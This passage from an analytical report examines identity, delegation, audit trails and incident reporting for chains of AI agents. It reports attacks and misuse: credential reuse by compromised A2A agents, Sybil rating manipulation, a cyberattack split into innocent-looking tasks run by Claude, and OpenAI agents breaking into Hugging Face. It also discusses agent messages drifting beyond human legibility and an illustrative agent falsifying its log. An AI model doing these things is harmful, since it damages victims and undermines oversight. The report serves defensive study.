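5. X's assistant checks the issuer's list of revoked credentials, in case Y has lost control of its key or the issuer has withdrawn its support.

X now knows which company to hold responsible if the comparison turns out to be rigged. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has a common format for such statements, called verifiable credentials. It also has a standard for decentralised identifiers. An owner can create one without a registrar, and others can use it to find the owner's public keys. On its own, a decentralised identifier shows only that whoever is using it today holds the same keys as whoever used it yesterday. One owner can create thousands of them, so a counterparty that wants to know the owner's name still depends on the issuer's check in step 1.

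Many people give an agent their own password. *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that a business may then be unable to tell the agent from the user. It says every agent should have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of whoever operates it.

### Authority that narrows at each handoff

One party may know exactly who another is and still need to limit what the other's agent can do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates identity binding, which establishes who acts for whom, from delegation, which limits the authority each agent receives.

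Suppose the user authorises X's assistant to buy one washing machine for up to €600 before midnight. The assistant gives Y's agent only the right to compare prices, until 6 pm. Y's agent gives Z's tool only the right to read offers from three shops. Each party signs its own handoff and attaches the earlier ones, so a shop can check the whole chain back to the user. The authority at the end of the chain is what every link allows:

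A = A₀ ∩ A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ,

where A₀ is what the user granted, A₁ to Aₙ are what the successive handoffs passed on, and ∩ means the part that two sets of permissions have in common. If Y's agent wrote "buy anything" into its handoff, Z's tool still couldn't buy anything, because Y's agent never had that right.

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, built a working system for MCP and A2A. It uses tokens, which are small signed files that grant access. Each handoff adds 340 to 380 bytes to the token, and checking a chain of five handoffs takes less than a millisecond, so size and speed are clearly not what prevents its use. The system rejected all 600 attacks that Prakash tried, though attackers may think of others.

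A2A itself has no such chain. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, reports that the identity of whoever started a task gets lost after several handoffs, and that a compromised agent in the middle can keep the credentials it forwards and reuse them. It recommends a signed token that names the originator and every agent along the way. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion from experiments with chains of A2A agents. Alternatively, a custodian can hold the credentials and carry out operations at the agent's request after checking that they are permitted, so the agent never has a password to leak.

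However, narrowing each handoff doesn't limit total spending. If X's assistant asks ten agents to find a washing machine and lets each spend up to €600, no handoff exceeds the user's limit, but the agents could spend €6,000 between them. X could limit each agent to €60, but that wouldn't be enough to buy a washing machine. The practical solution is to make all ten agents check a running total before they pay. X can easily provide this when it hires all ten, but it is much harder when the agents belong to people who don't know of each other.

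### Signed tools, declared limits and stop signals

Standards can carry more than identity and permissions. What they achieve depends on what the recipient can check for itself.

| What the standard carries | What the recipient can check | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who holds the key, and who vouched for them | Whether the agent is honest or works properly |
| Permissions | What the principal allowed, and until when | Whether many permitted actions add up to harm |
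| Signed tool | That the release comes from its publisher unaltered | Whether the publisher is honest |
| Declared limit | Whether the agent's requests match what its owner declared | Whether the agent behaves the same way elsewhere |
| Stop signal | Who sent it | Whether the other agents in the chain obey it |

Reid and colleagues recommend that publishers sign each release of a tool and that registries offer a way to verify the signature, so that Y's agent could check Z's tool before calling it. This would stop an attacker who uploads a fake under Z's name or alters the tool on its way to Y. Signing would probably have done little against the malicious skills on ClawHub, because the people who uploaded them could have signed them. A signed release also doesn't verify what a remote tool later returns, so an attacker who takes over Z's server could send false offers through a genuine tool.

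Declared limits are at an earlier stage. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, defines a file in which an agent's operator states its purpose and how often it expects to send requests. Enforcement would be up to websites, which could compare the declared rate with the actual one and slow down an agent that exceeds it.

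Limits that apply to each handoff separately can also fail as a group. Under MCP, an application that lacks permission should retry with new authorisation no more than a few times. But even small limits multiply across layers. In the retry example, three attempts at each of four layers produced 81 database reads. A limit that travels with the request would work better. If X's assistant attached an allowance of five attempts, and every layer had to draw on it, the database would receive at most five reads however long the chain was. Only an interface standard can supply this sort of constraint, because every layer has to interpret the allowance in the same way.

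The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes a Cancel Task operation. X's assistant can send it to Y's agent, but Y's software has to end the work and pass the cancellation on to anything it has called. Cancelling also won't reverse a purchase that has already gone through.

### What the current protocols leave optional

The Model Context Protocol lets the publisher of a server decide whether to use authorisation. A server that uses it over the web should follow OAuth 2.1, the latest draft of the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may use your calendar. Each access token is then valid for one named server, and a server must reject tokens meant for others and must not pass them on. The July 2026 revision, the largest since launch according to the maintainers' post at Model Context Protocol (2026), tightened these rules but kept authorisation optional. As the Agentic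 AI Foundation explains, an application must now check which authorisation service has answered it, if the answer names one, and may not reuse one service's credentials with another.

A2A has a similar gap. An agent card must list the agent's name, description and skills, among other things, but specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the provider, security schemes and signature as optional. A card can therefore be valid without naming the organisation behind the agent. AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, also describes signing a card and checking the signature as separate choices, so X's assistant may never check the signature even if Y signs its card.

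Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard from an IETF working group for identifying agents that visit websites. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how it works. The agent's operator publishes its public keys at a web address, and the agent signs each request and includes that address. The website fetches the keys and checks the signature, so it can recognise the same visitor later, even if it comes from a different machine. This improves on the user-agent string, which anyone can fake.

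A valid signature proves "nothing about who operates the Agent, whether the Agent is benign", in the draft's wording, or whether the agent has permission for what it is doing. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and set up another. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest agents that want to be recognised. The protocol would therefore not have settled Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, which had declined to label its assistant.

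Measurements suggest that many tool publishers make little use of the available authentication methods. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live servers on the internet. About 41% let anyone use their tools without authentication, 29% relied on a fixed key or token, and 30% used OAuth. Most of the open servers the team examined were tests or demonstrations, which makes the 41% less alarming, but one gave strangers access to more than 5,000 customer records.

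Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 of the servers with OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. The sample was not random. The tests required servers that register new applications automatically, and strict company access controls blocked testing of 316 servers. Those were probably among the better protected, so the result may overstate how common the flaws are. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports authentication deficiencies in 380 of 414 servers audited in July 2026, and Prakash cites a scan of about 2,000 servers in which none had authentication. The samples and definitions differ too much for a single estimate, but in all three, most servers had flawed or missing authentication.

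### What the standards bodies have produced

On 17 February 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three lines of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into agent security and identity. NIST can't compel anyone to adopt the results. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects them to matter anyway, because companies and regulators often build NIST's frameworks into purchasing rules and supervision.

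The identity work had begun slightly earlier, at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to show how existing standards such as OAuth could be applied to agents. They also asked how to handle delegation and how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys. They limited the first phase to agents inside companies, where the owner has more control. A later phase might cover agents from untrusted outside sources, which are the main problem in an open ecosystem.

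*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference session on 10 November, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST has since published a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub, where it takes feedback on a rolling basis (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). In November, the demonstration was still at the planning stage.

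Web Bot Auth is further along but not finished. The working group was due to hand over its main specifications by 30 April 2026, according to the explainer *web-bot-auth*, and the September text was still a draft. Cloudflare, the internet company where Meunier works, already checks the signatures for websites that use its services.

Several W3C community groups are working on overlapping problems. The *Agent Identity Registry Protocol Community Group*, proposed in April 2026, plans to combine decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials with levels of trust and rules for revocation. The *AI Agent Protocol Community Group* also covers identity and published a first draft in August 2025. Its chairs invited the founders of the *Agent Trust Protocol (ATP) Community Group* to start a third group. Anyone can propose a community group, and the W3C doesn't endorse a group's results by hosting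 it. Individuals have also published designs, including Singla's (2026) *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)*, a decentralised scheme with the same name as Prakash's.

Some competition between standards is healthy this early, but an identity standard is useful only if both sides of a handoff support it. If X's assistant understands one format and Y's agent presents another, X learns no more than it would from an agent without a credential. People working on these standards see the need for them. At a meeting in April 2026, the W3C's credentials group adopted a ban on bots on its mailing list and saw a demonstration of another identity standard for agents (W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026)).

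### One owner with 21 identities

Identity matters most for collective behaviour when a system counts agents, as rating and voting systems do. Suppose one owner registers 21 comparison agents with the blockchain standard ERC-8004, and each gives the other 20 five stars. The 420 ratings give every agent a perfect score from what look like 20 customers. ERC-8004 forbids owners to rate their own agents, but it identifies an owner by a digital wallet, and one person can have 21 wallets. At the median fees Xiong and colleagues measured, submitting the ratings would cost about $23 on Ethereum and $1.13 on Base. If X's assistant picks the comparison agent with the best rating, it may pass over Y, an honest agent with 50 real customers and an average rating of 4.6.

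This kind of Sybil attack already happens. Xiong and colleagues used patterns of coordinated behaviour to class 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as Sybils. Without those reviewers' feedback, 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base had no valid rating left. The researchers couldn't see who owned the wallets, so they may have misjudged some reviewers, but the scores on BNB Smart Chain and Base would be trustworthy only if the method were badly wrong. ERC-8004 identities are also transferable tokens, so a dishonest owner could buy an agent with a good record instead of faking a record.

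Binding agents to principals would defeat the simple version of the attack. If the registry linked every agent to a verified principal and ignored ratings between agents of the same principal, none of the 420 ratings would count. The owner could get around this by founding 20 more companies or paying people to lend their names, but either costs far more than opening wallets. On Moltbook, the same rule would have reduced 1.5 million apparent participants to about 17,000. It would not catch a seller who bribes real customers for good reviews, or an attacker who takes over other people's agents, because the identities involved are genuine.

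Proof of personhood applies the same idea to people by giving each person one credential, based on a biometric check or ties to existing members. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that this can't work for agents directly, because an agent has no body and its owner can easily copy it. A person could still vouch for a fixed number of agents. With a limit of five, the owner of the 21 agents would need at least four accomplices. That makes fraud harder, but a market in rented credentials could make it easier again.

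Another approach limits what fake identities can gain without identifying their owners. It treats trust as flowing from X through a network of past payments, each of which can carry no more trust than the sum paid. If the only link between X's network and the 21 agents is a single €5 purchase by an honest buyer, at most €5 of trust can reach them, and adding another 21,000 fake agents behind that link does not raise the limit. *AgentValve* (2026) uses such a bound to limit how much money a buyer's agent puts at risk.

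*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rated sellers this way, using 66 million payments that agents made over 157 days. In simulated attacks, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what the targeted buyers had spent in total, and was about 23 times harder than with a standard method based on similarity between buyers. The payments averaged only about nine cents, though, so 20% of a buyer's spending may still be a small sum. Honest newcomers also start with no connections. And if a highly rated seller cheats, the buyer still doesn't know whom to sue.

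### What identification costs in privacy

A website can track any identifier it can recognise. Meunier and Major advise operators to use keys that represent a company or a role, because a key tied to one person could be used to profile them. This works for a company with a million customers, since its key doesn't single out any of them. But when someone runs an agent at home, the key represents only that person, so every site that sees it can recognise them, and sites that share data can piece together what they read and buy. The alternative is to use a large provider's agent, which protects the user from the websites but lets the provider see everything.

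An issuer can soften the trade-off by checking a person's identity once and then giving them a different pseudonym for each site. A shop can ban the pseudonym, and the person can't get another for that shop. Shops can't combine their records on a person, but they also can't warn each other about a fraudster. If the issuer keeps the link between names and pseudonyms, a court can identify a fraudster, but a government may also be able to identify a dissident whose agent gathered banned news. Without that link, each person is still limited to one pseudonym per site, but nobody can be identified and held answerable.

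It seems reasonable to ask for more proof of identity as the stakes rise. A shop has little need to know whose agent is reading its prices, but it has good reason to know who is responsible for an order of 500 washing machines. Requiring such proof for every interaction would also exclude people who lack the documents an issuer asks for.

### Revocation without a central service

Suppose a thief steals the private key of Y's agent. Y can report the theft to its issuer within minutes, but X's assistant is protected only once it learns of the revocation. Web Bot Auth has no revocation mechanism. Instead, the operator removes the stolen key from its published list, and each website stops accepting the key when it next refreshes its copy. The draft's sample list allows websites to keep a copy for 24 hours, so a thief could keep using the key for up to a day after the operator removes it.

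More frequent checks narrow the window but make websites depend more on the list being reachable. If 10,000 websites refresh every five minutes instead of once a day, the operator answers 2.88 million requests a day instead of 10,000, and a brief outage affects all of the websites. Meunier and Major therefore tell websites not to discard stored keys just because the list is unreachable, since one operator's outage could otherwise disable its agents everywhere.

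Credentials that expire after an hour avoid most of the problem and suit services that come and go. *Exposed by Design* reports that 193 of 464 MCP servers confirmed in one survey were missing from the next, three days later. But somebody has to renew the credentials every hour, so the issuer must be reachable almost all the time, much like a central service.

Delegation also makes permission harder to withdraw. If the user withdraws permission from X's assistant, Y's agent and Z's tool should lose the authority they got through it. But Y's agent may also be working for another customer, whose job should continue. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that cuts individual links and lets a shared agent continue as long as at least one independent chain of permission remains. This requires somebody to know the links, but in an open chain X may not know that Z exists.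 *A2ABreak* also lists a flaw that lets an agent keep receiving information after its access has been revoked, because a connection is still open.

Even if revocation works perfectly, it affects only parties that check the issuer's list. An agent whose credential is revoked could get another from a second issuer, unless the issuers share their decisions and identify the agent by the same name.

### Agents that opt out, and verified agents that cause harm

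Standards have more force when a company that agents depend on requires them. A payment network that accepted agent purchases only with a valid credential would affect even agent owners who have never heard of the NIST initiative. But an agent without a credential can act as the user through the user's own browser, as Comet does. Meunier and Major warn websites not to draw conclusions from a missing signature, because most requests have none. A rule for agents therefore works only as well as shops can tell agents from people, which gets harder as agents improve. Convenience may do more than the rule, because NIST's specialists expect people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also the easy one.

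Among agents that do identify themselves, identity helps limit harm that arises when a few owners run many agents. In the earlier example, a service can answer 10,000 requests a second but gets 50,000 from 10,000 agents limited to five each. If 100 verified owners run 100 agents each, the service can cap each owner at, say, 50 requests a second, which reduces the maximum total to 5,000. If each agent has a different owner, the same cap changes nothing, because each owner is already below it.

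The German petrol stations were in that second position. Each already had a known owner and a fixed address, so a credential would have added nothing that drivers or regulators needed. They did not know which software each station used or how the programs responded to one another.

A credential could in principle include details such as the model an agent runs on. A marketplace could then see that most of its buyers depend on the same model and might all make the same mistake. Reid and colleagues note that in open environments nobody can currently observe this shared dependence, and disclosures can rarely be verified. A signature would prove which deployer named the model, but not that the deployer told the truth.

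## What can audit trails establish?

X can use a credential to identify the company responsible for an agent, but needs an audit trail to find out what the agent did. An audit trail is a record of who did what, on whose authority and in what order, made so that others can check it. A good trail can show where a chain of agents went wrong and whether anyone has since edited the record, but not whether an entry was true when an agent wrote it. Nobody can see a pattern across thousands of owners until somebody combines their records.

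### What a useful record holds

In a blog post on liability for multi-agent systems, Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a record of every handoff, stating which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. The record becomes much more useful if it also names the principal, the agent's authority, the time and the previous step. When Y's agent calls Z's tool to compare washing machines, the entry could look like this:

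| Field | Entry | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Y's comparison agent, its version and its developer | Which software acted |
| Principal | Company Y, serving a customer of X | Whom it acted for |
| Instruction | Rank washing machines under €600 by price | What it asked for |
| Output | A ranked list of 12 machines | What it got back |
| Authority | Permission to read offers until 6 pm | Whether it was allowed to ask |
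| Time | 10:00:06 to 10:00:09 | When it happened |
| Link | A reference to the request from X's assistant | Which earlier step led to this one |

Recorded times alone can't establish the order of events, because different companies' clocks differ. If Y's clock is ten seconds slow, Y's agent appears to call Z's tool before X's assistant has asked for anything. The link still gives the right order.

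OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for following a request through many programs, has published conventions for agents. According to Srinivasan, they standardise how to trace an agent's actions, tool calls and decision points. In such tracing, the first program gives a task a random identifier, and each later program copies it into its own records. An investigator could then join the logs of X, Y and Z without working out what each company's fields mean. But Y still decides whether to keep a log, how long to keep it, and who can see it. Srinivasan says interactions between agents are typically unlogged and hard to reconstruct.

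### How hashing exposes later changes

Y controls its own log and might want to edit it after a complaint. A hash function makes this detectable. It turns any text into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find a second text with the same one. Each new fingerprint covers both the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁),

where eᵢ is the i-th entry, hᵢ its fingerprint and H the hash function. Changing an old entry therefore changes every fingerprint after it.

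A toy version shows the effect. Let each entry be a price, start with h₀ = 0, and let hᵢ be the last three digits of 7hᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ. Y's agent receives offers of €540, €610 and €590, and recommends the €590 machine because its seller pays Y. The fingerprints are 540, 390 and 320. When the user complains, Y changes the first offer to €640, so that €590 looks like the best price. The fingerprints become 640, 90 and 220. If Y's agent sent the number 320 to X along with its recommendation, X can prove that Y changed the log. (With this toy function, Y could easily adjust another entry to get back to 320. Real hash functions prevent that.)

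The method works only if somebody outside Y holds a fingerprint. Otherwise Y can edit the entry and recalculate everything that follows. If Y deposits a fingerprint with an outsider once an hour, it can still rewrite up to an hour of entries undetected, so sending one with every handoff is better.

Hashing also can't reveal an event that Y never recorded, or an entry that was false from the start. If Y's agent received an offer of €540 and immediately wrote down €640, all the hashes would match. X would need Z's record of the same offer to notice the lie.

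### One failed purchase, with and without Y's records

Suppose the user wanted a new washing machine and X's assistant bought a refurbished one. If everyone kept full records, an investigator could follow the purchase step by step:

1. The user asks X's assistant for the cheapest new machine under €600.
2. X's assistant asks Y's agent to rank new machines under €600.
3. Y's agent asks Z's tool to rank machines under €600.
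4. Z's tool returns a list headed by a machine at €390, labelled "refurbished".
5. Y's agent passes on the list without the labels.
6. X's assistant buys the machine at the top.

Y dropped the word "new" in step 3 and the label in step 5. X might have caught the problem by checking the product page before buying, but the records leave little doubt that it began with Y.

If Y kept no log, X can see that it asked for new machines and got back a list with no labels. But X can't tell from its own records whether Y's agent dropped the condition or passed it on to Z's tool, which ignored it. X may not even know that Z took part.

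Z's log would settle the matter, because it contains a request without the word "new" and a reply with the label. But X would have to find Z and then the right entry. If Z's tool answered 3,000 similar requests in that minute, the time and wording wouldn't be enough to identify the entry. If X's assistant had created an identifier and Y's agent had passed it on, X could use it to pick out the entry, even though Y kept no records. Requiring agents to pass on an identifier is therefore worthwhile even where nobody can make their owners keep logs.

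### How quickly the gaps add up

If a chain has five handoffs, and each is recorded independently with probability p, the chance that the audit trail is complete is p⁵. If the sender and the recipient each record the handoff independently with probability p, it goes unrecorded only when both fail, and the chance of a complete trail rises to [1 − (1 − p)²]⁵.

| Chance that each record exists | Whole chain survives with one record per handoff | Whole chain survives with two records per handoff |
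|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 59% | 95% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 24% |

To keep complete records of nine in ten chains of handoffs, companies would have to record about 98% of handoffs if one side keeps records, but only 86% each if both sides do.

Gaps in the records are unlikely to be independent in practice. If 80% of chains run on platforms that log everything and the other 20% run where nobody logs anything, 80% of chains are recorded in full, rather than the 33% expected if gaps were independent. But a publisher that sells places in its rankings has more reason than most to keep no records, so the harmful chains may have worse coverage than the average suggests. An incomplete record can still be useful, because at p = 0.8 an average of four of the five handoffs are recorded, and the fault may well be in one of them.

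### Trade secrets and unreadable messages

An honest company may also have good reasons to withhold its log. Y's log shows which tools Y relies on, how it instructs its agent and what its other customers are buying. Y could keep the full entry and give X only the fingerprint. In a dispute, an auditor or court could read the entry and check it against the fingerprint X holds, without revealing the rest of Y's business information to X.

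X may be able to work out a short entry from its fingerprint. If X knows that the entry contains only a price in whole euros below €600, it can calculate all 599 possible fingerprints and see which one matches. Y can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it and revealing the number only to the auditor. Y could still delete an entry that looks bad. X could then show that Y had committed itself to some record and failed to produce it, but not what the record contained.

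Even a complete log is of limited use if people can't understand it. Reid and colleagues list communication between agents that "drifts beyond human legibility" among the safety concerns raised by multi-agent systems. Agents' messages could become unreadable without the agents trying to hide anything, for example if they shorten messages to save money. Suppose Y's agent sends Z's tool the message "wm <600 !r". The log proves that the agent sent those characters, but not whether "!r" meant "no refurbished machines" or "refurbished machines first".

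An investigator could resend the message with and without "!r" and compare the lists, provided Z still runs the same version of the tool. Logging actions as well as messages helps too, because a payment or a deleted file is easy to understand even when the conversation that led to it isn't. An interface standard could require named fields such as "condition: new", though agents could still use private shorthand in any field that accepts free text.

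According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Those reports are about models, so they are not evidence that messages between agents have already become unreadable.

### Three uses that need different data

Records are necessary for tracing a bad purchase, proving that a company follows a rule and spotting unusual behaviour across a whole population, but an audit trail built for one of these purposes may be useless for another.

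| Use | Data it needs | Effect of gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing one chain | The contents of every handoff in one task, from every company involved | One gap can hide the cause |
| Proving compliance | One company's records of every relevant action, or a random sample, and the rule that applied | A gap can hide a breach |
| Seeing a population-wide pattern | A few facts from many owners over the same period | Small, if the gaps are random |

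Suppose X says its assistant never exceeds a user's spending limit. To prove this, X has to produce every purchase together with its limit, not just one well-documented example, and an auditor has to be satisfied that none is missing. The hash chain would reveal a purchase that X removed later, but not one that X never logged. The auditor could look for unlogged purchases by comparing X's total with the payment company's.

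Detecting a collective behaviour takes much less detail about each agent than tracing a chain of handoffs does. Suppose that about 200 of a million shopping agents switch seller in a normal minute, and then one day 10,000 switch within a minute of the same price cut. Each owner's log would show only one sensible decision, but a 1% sample of the agents would contain about 100 switches instead of the usual two. The sample would have to be random, which rules out relying on volunteers. The same 1% coverage would be useless for tracing a chain of five handoffs, because the chance of capturing all five would be one in ten billion.

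Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring agents by mapping their interactions and looking for groups that form stable, busy connections. They also suggest tracking how hard a task the most capable groups can complete, and how often new collaborations produce new abilities. They expect such abilities may appear gradually, in which case a trend would be more informative than a fixed threshold. The map needs only a record of who contacted whom, which companies may be more willing to share than the messages. It would miss agents that influence each other without contact, as the pricing programs at German petrol stations may have done.

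The petrol researchers had to infer which stations used the software. One more field in the price data, naming each station's pricing software, would have removed that uncertainty.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

The best precedent for reconstructing a collective failure is the investigation of the US market crash of 6 May 2010. Share and futures prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered soon afterwards. Some shares briefly traded at one cent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, had to work out why.

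Investigators eventually concluded that the trigger for the May 6 flash crash was a trader selling 75,000 futures contracts as a hedge, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The trader used an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. A rule like this sells faster when other people trade more, even if they are trading because prices are falling. It would sell 4,500 contracts after a minute in which 50,000 changed hands, and 13,500 after a minute in which 150,000 did.

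*Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010) identified a trader who was only selling and accounted for about 9% of volume, but noted that this trader and others had carried out hedges of similar size before. The trader's own log would have shown an algorithm following its owner's instructions. To understand why this hedge ended differently, the regulators' staff needed to know what everyone else was doing at the time.

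Reconstructing the trading was difficult even though the exchanges kept records. About 250 firms had handled orders in one type of futures contract during the hour of the crash, for thousands of accounts. The staff first concentrated on the ten largest buyers and the ten largest sellers. For shares, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010), the SEC analysed data on more than 19 billion traded shares and on the best quotes for more than 7,800 securities, at every exchange and for every millisecond of the day. The preliminary report described the work as "an enormous undertaking" and the collection of data as "neither standardized nor fully automated".

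The preliminary report came out on 18 May, 12 days after the crash, and mostly contained hypotheses. Staff had found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, but could not rule them out. It took 147 days to explain the crash, which had lasted minutes; the final report came out on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

Better data alone would not have settled whether the New York Stock Exchange helped or hurt by slowing trading in some shares. Some people thought the slowdown made things worse by sending orders to other exchanges, and others thought it gave buyers time to come in. An audit trail can show where the orders went but not what would have happened without the slowdown, so investigators also need simulations or comparisons with similar days.

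#### The consolidated audit trail

A month after the crash, the SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2010) proposed a single record of orders across all US share markets. The SEC argued that its staff and the exchanges needed such data to monitor trading that crosses markets, investigate violations and reconstruct events. The final rule, the SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), was adopted in July 2012. It requires the exchanges to record customers and orders in one system that follows each order from its creation, through any changes, to its execution or cancellation. The SEC said this would help it reconstruct market-wide events accurately and quickly.

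The exchanges submitted their plan for the system on 27 February 2015, almost five years after the crash, according to the SEC's *CAT NMS Plan Order Supporting Statement*. When the SEC ordered the trail, it had analysed only the cost of preparing the plan, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts the Consolidated Audit Trail Rule*. It put off analysing the cost of building and running the system until the exchanges had submitted the plan.

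The trail also reduces investors' privacy. Regulators need customer information to see that orders placed through five brokers come from one person. But a database that links orders to customers can reveal an investor's trading across every market, so thieves would value it and insiders could misuse it.

A similar trail for AI agents would be harder to build. Share trading takes place on registered exchanges, and the SEC could order all of them to take part. Nobody has that authority over every agent on the internet. A marketplace or payment network could still build a consolidated trail for its own participants that would show collective behaviour confined to its service.

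### Serious-incident reports under the EU AI Act

Companies can also report only serious incidents, which is much cheaper than collecting every record. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required such reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

The EU's AI Act has a separate reporting rule for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Under EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must tell the national authority about any serious incident. An incident is serious if it leads directly or indirectly to one of the following:

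- A death or serious harm to someone's health
- Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- A breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- Serious harm to property or the environment

The provider has 15 days to report an incident, or 10 if someone has died. The limit is two days for disrupted infrastructure and for some breaches that affect several EU countries. The provider must then investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists changes to log files as one example of what to consider. The rule protects evidence after an incident, but only the evidence the provider has.

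#### One system and one event

In January 2026, Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticised the draft guidance for assuming that a single system causes an incident in a single event. Their example was a cyberattack that Anthropic had reported two months earlier. The attackers had split the work into tasks that looked innocent and had Claude carry them out separately. The harm came from the tasks together, so it was unclear whether the draft would require anyone to report any one event.

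The criticism is largely right, but part of the problem is in the Act itself, which defines a serious incident as one involving "an AI system". New guidance could interpret those words broadly but couldn't replace them. The draft guidance does accept indirect causes, such as a faulty scan analysis that leads a doctor to the wrong treatment. It also quotes a better definition, from the OECD, which covers a "series of events" and "one or more AI systems".

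Under the draft's test, an incident or malfunction causes a harm if the harm would not have occurred, or would probably not have occurred, without it. This works quite well for a chain. If Y's agent drops a safety condition and someone gets hurt, the injury would not have happened without Y's mistake, even though Z's tool and X's assistant also played a part.

Checking whether harm would have happened without a particular agent or system is a poor test of causation when many agents act together. Suppose a control system can handle 10,000 requests a second, but 10,000 high-risk agents each send it five a second, and the overload permanently damages a power grid. Removing any one agent would still leave 49,995 requests a second, so no single agent passes the test. If one provider had supplied 9,000 of the agents, removing them all would leave only 5,000 requests a second, so that provider's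 system would count as a cause. But if each agent came from a different provider, possibly no provider would have to report anything.

The range of systems that Article 73 covers is a bigger limitation for most open ecosystems. A shopping assistant or a petrol station's pricing software would probably not count as high-risk, so it would fall outside the article even if the definition of an incident were much better.

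#### What the EU adopted, and when it applies

The duty to report was due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed it in the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments published on 24 July 2026. The duty now applies from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* explains. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September but had not published a final version when the amendments came out, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. It therefore still had time to address the criticism before anyone had to report.

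The amendments also give more power to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. It will receive serious-incident reports and become the sole supervisor of two groups of AI systems: those built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and those inside very large online platforms (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)). One office that sees reports about several large platforms is more likely to notice a common cause than authorities in 27 countries that each see only a few.

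Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. OpenAI told the office that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one for future incidents. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and where these had affected the EU. Answers from several companies could reveal a trend, but a count of incidents doesn't show how agents interacted.

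Providers can also report an incident only after they learn that their system was involved. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). In an open ecosystem, the victim will often be the first to notice an attack and may not know whose agents carried it out. Fernández Ashman and colleagues point out that the draft guidance gives outsiders such as users and researchers no formal way to report what they have seen.

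## Who is liable for harm that no single agent caused?

When a chain of agents causes harm, courts can usually hold somebody liable under existing law, as long as they can trace what happened and somebody in the chain did something wrong. Existing law works much less well when many agents each behave acceptably but together cause harm.

Suppose that, in the washing machine purchase, Z's tool returns a list headed by a machine labelled "recalled: fire risk". Y's agent passes on the list without the labels, and X's assistant buys the machine, which sets fire to the user's kitchen and causes €20,000 of damage. The manufacturer would normally pay, but it has gone bankrupt, so the user seeks compensation from X, Y and Z.

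### Product liability

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. In US law, a manufacturer is strictly liable if an item left the factory with a flaw that its design did not intend, meaning that it has to pay even if it was careful. But if the design itself was unsafe, the victim generally has to show that a safer one was reasonable. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, notes that most harmful AI outputs come from training, which courts usually treat as part of the design. The user would therefore have to prove nearly as much as in a negligence case. Herbosch suggests treating poor training data like a factory flaw, which would make the developer strictly liable.

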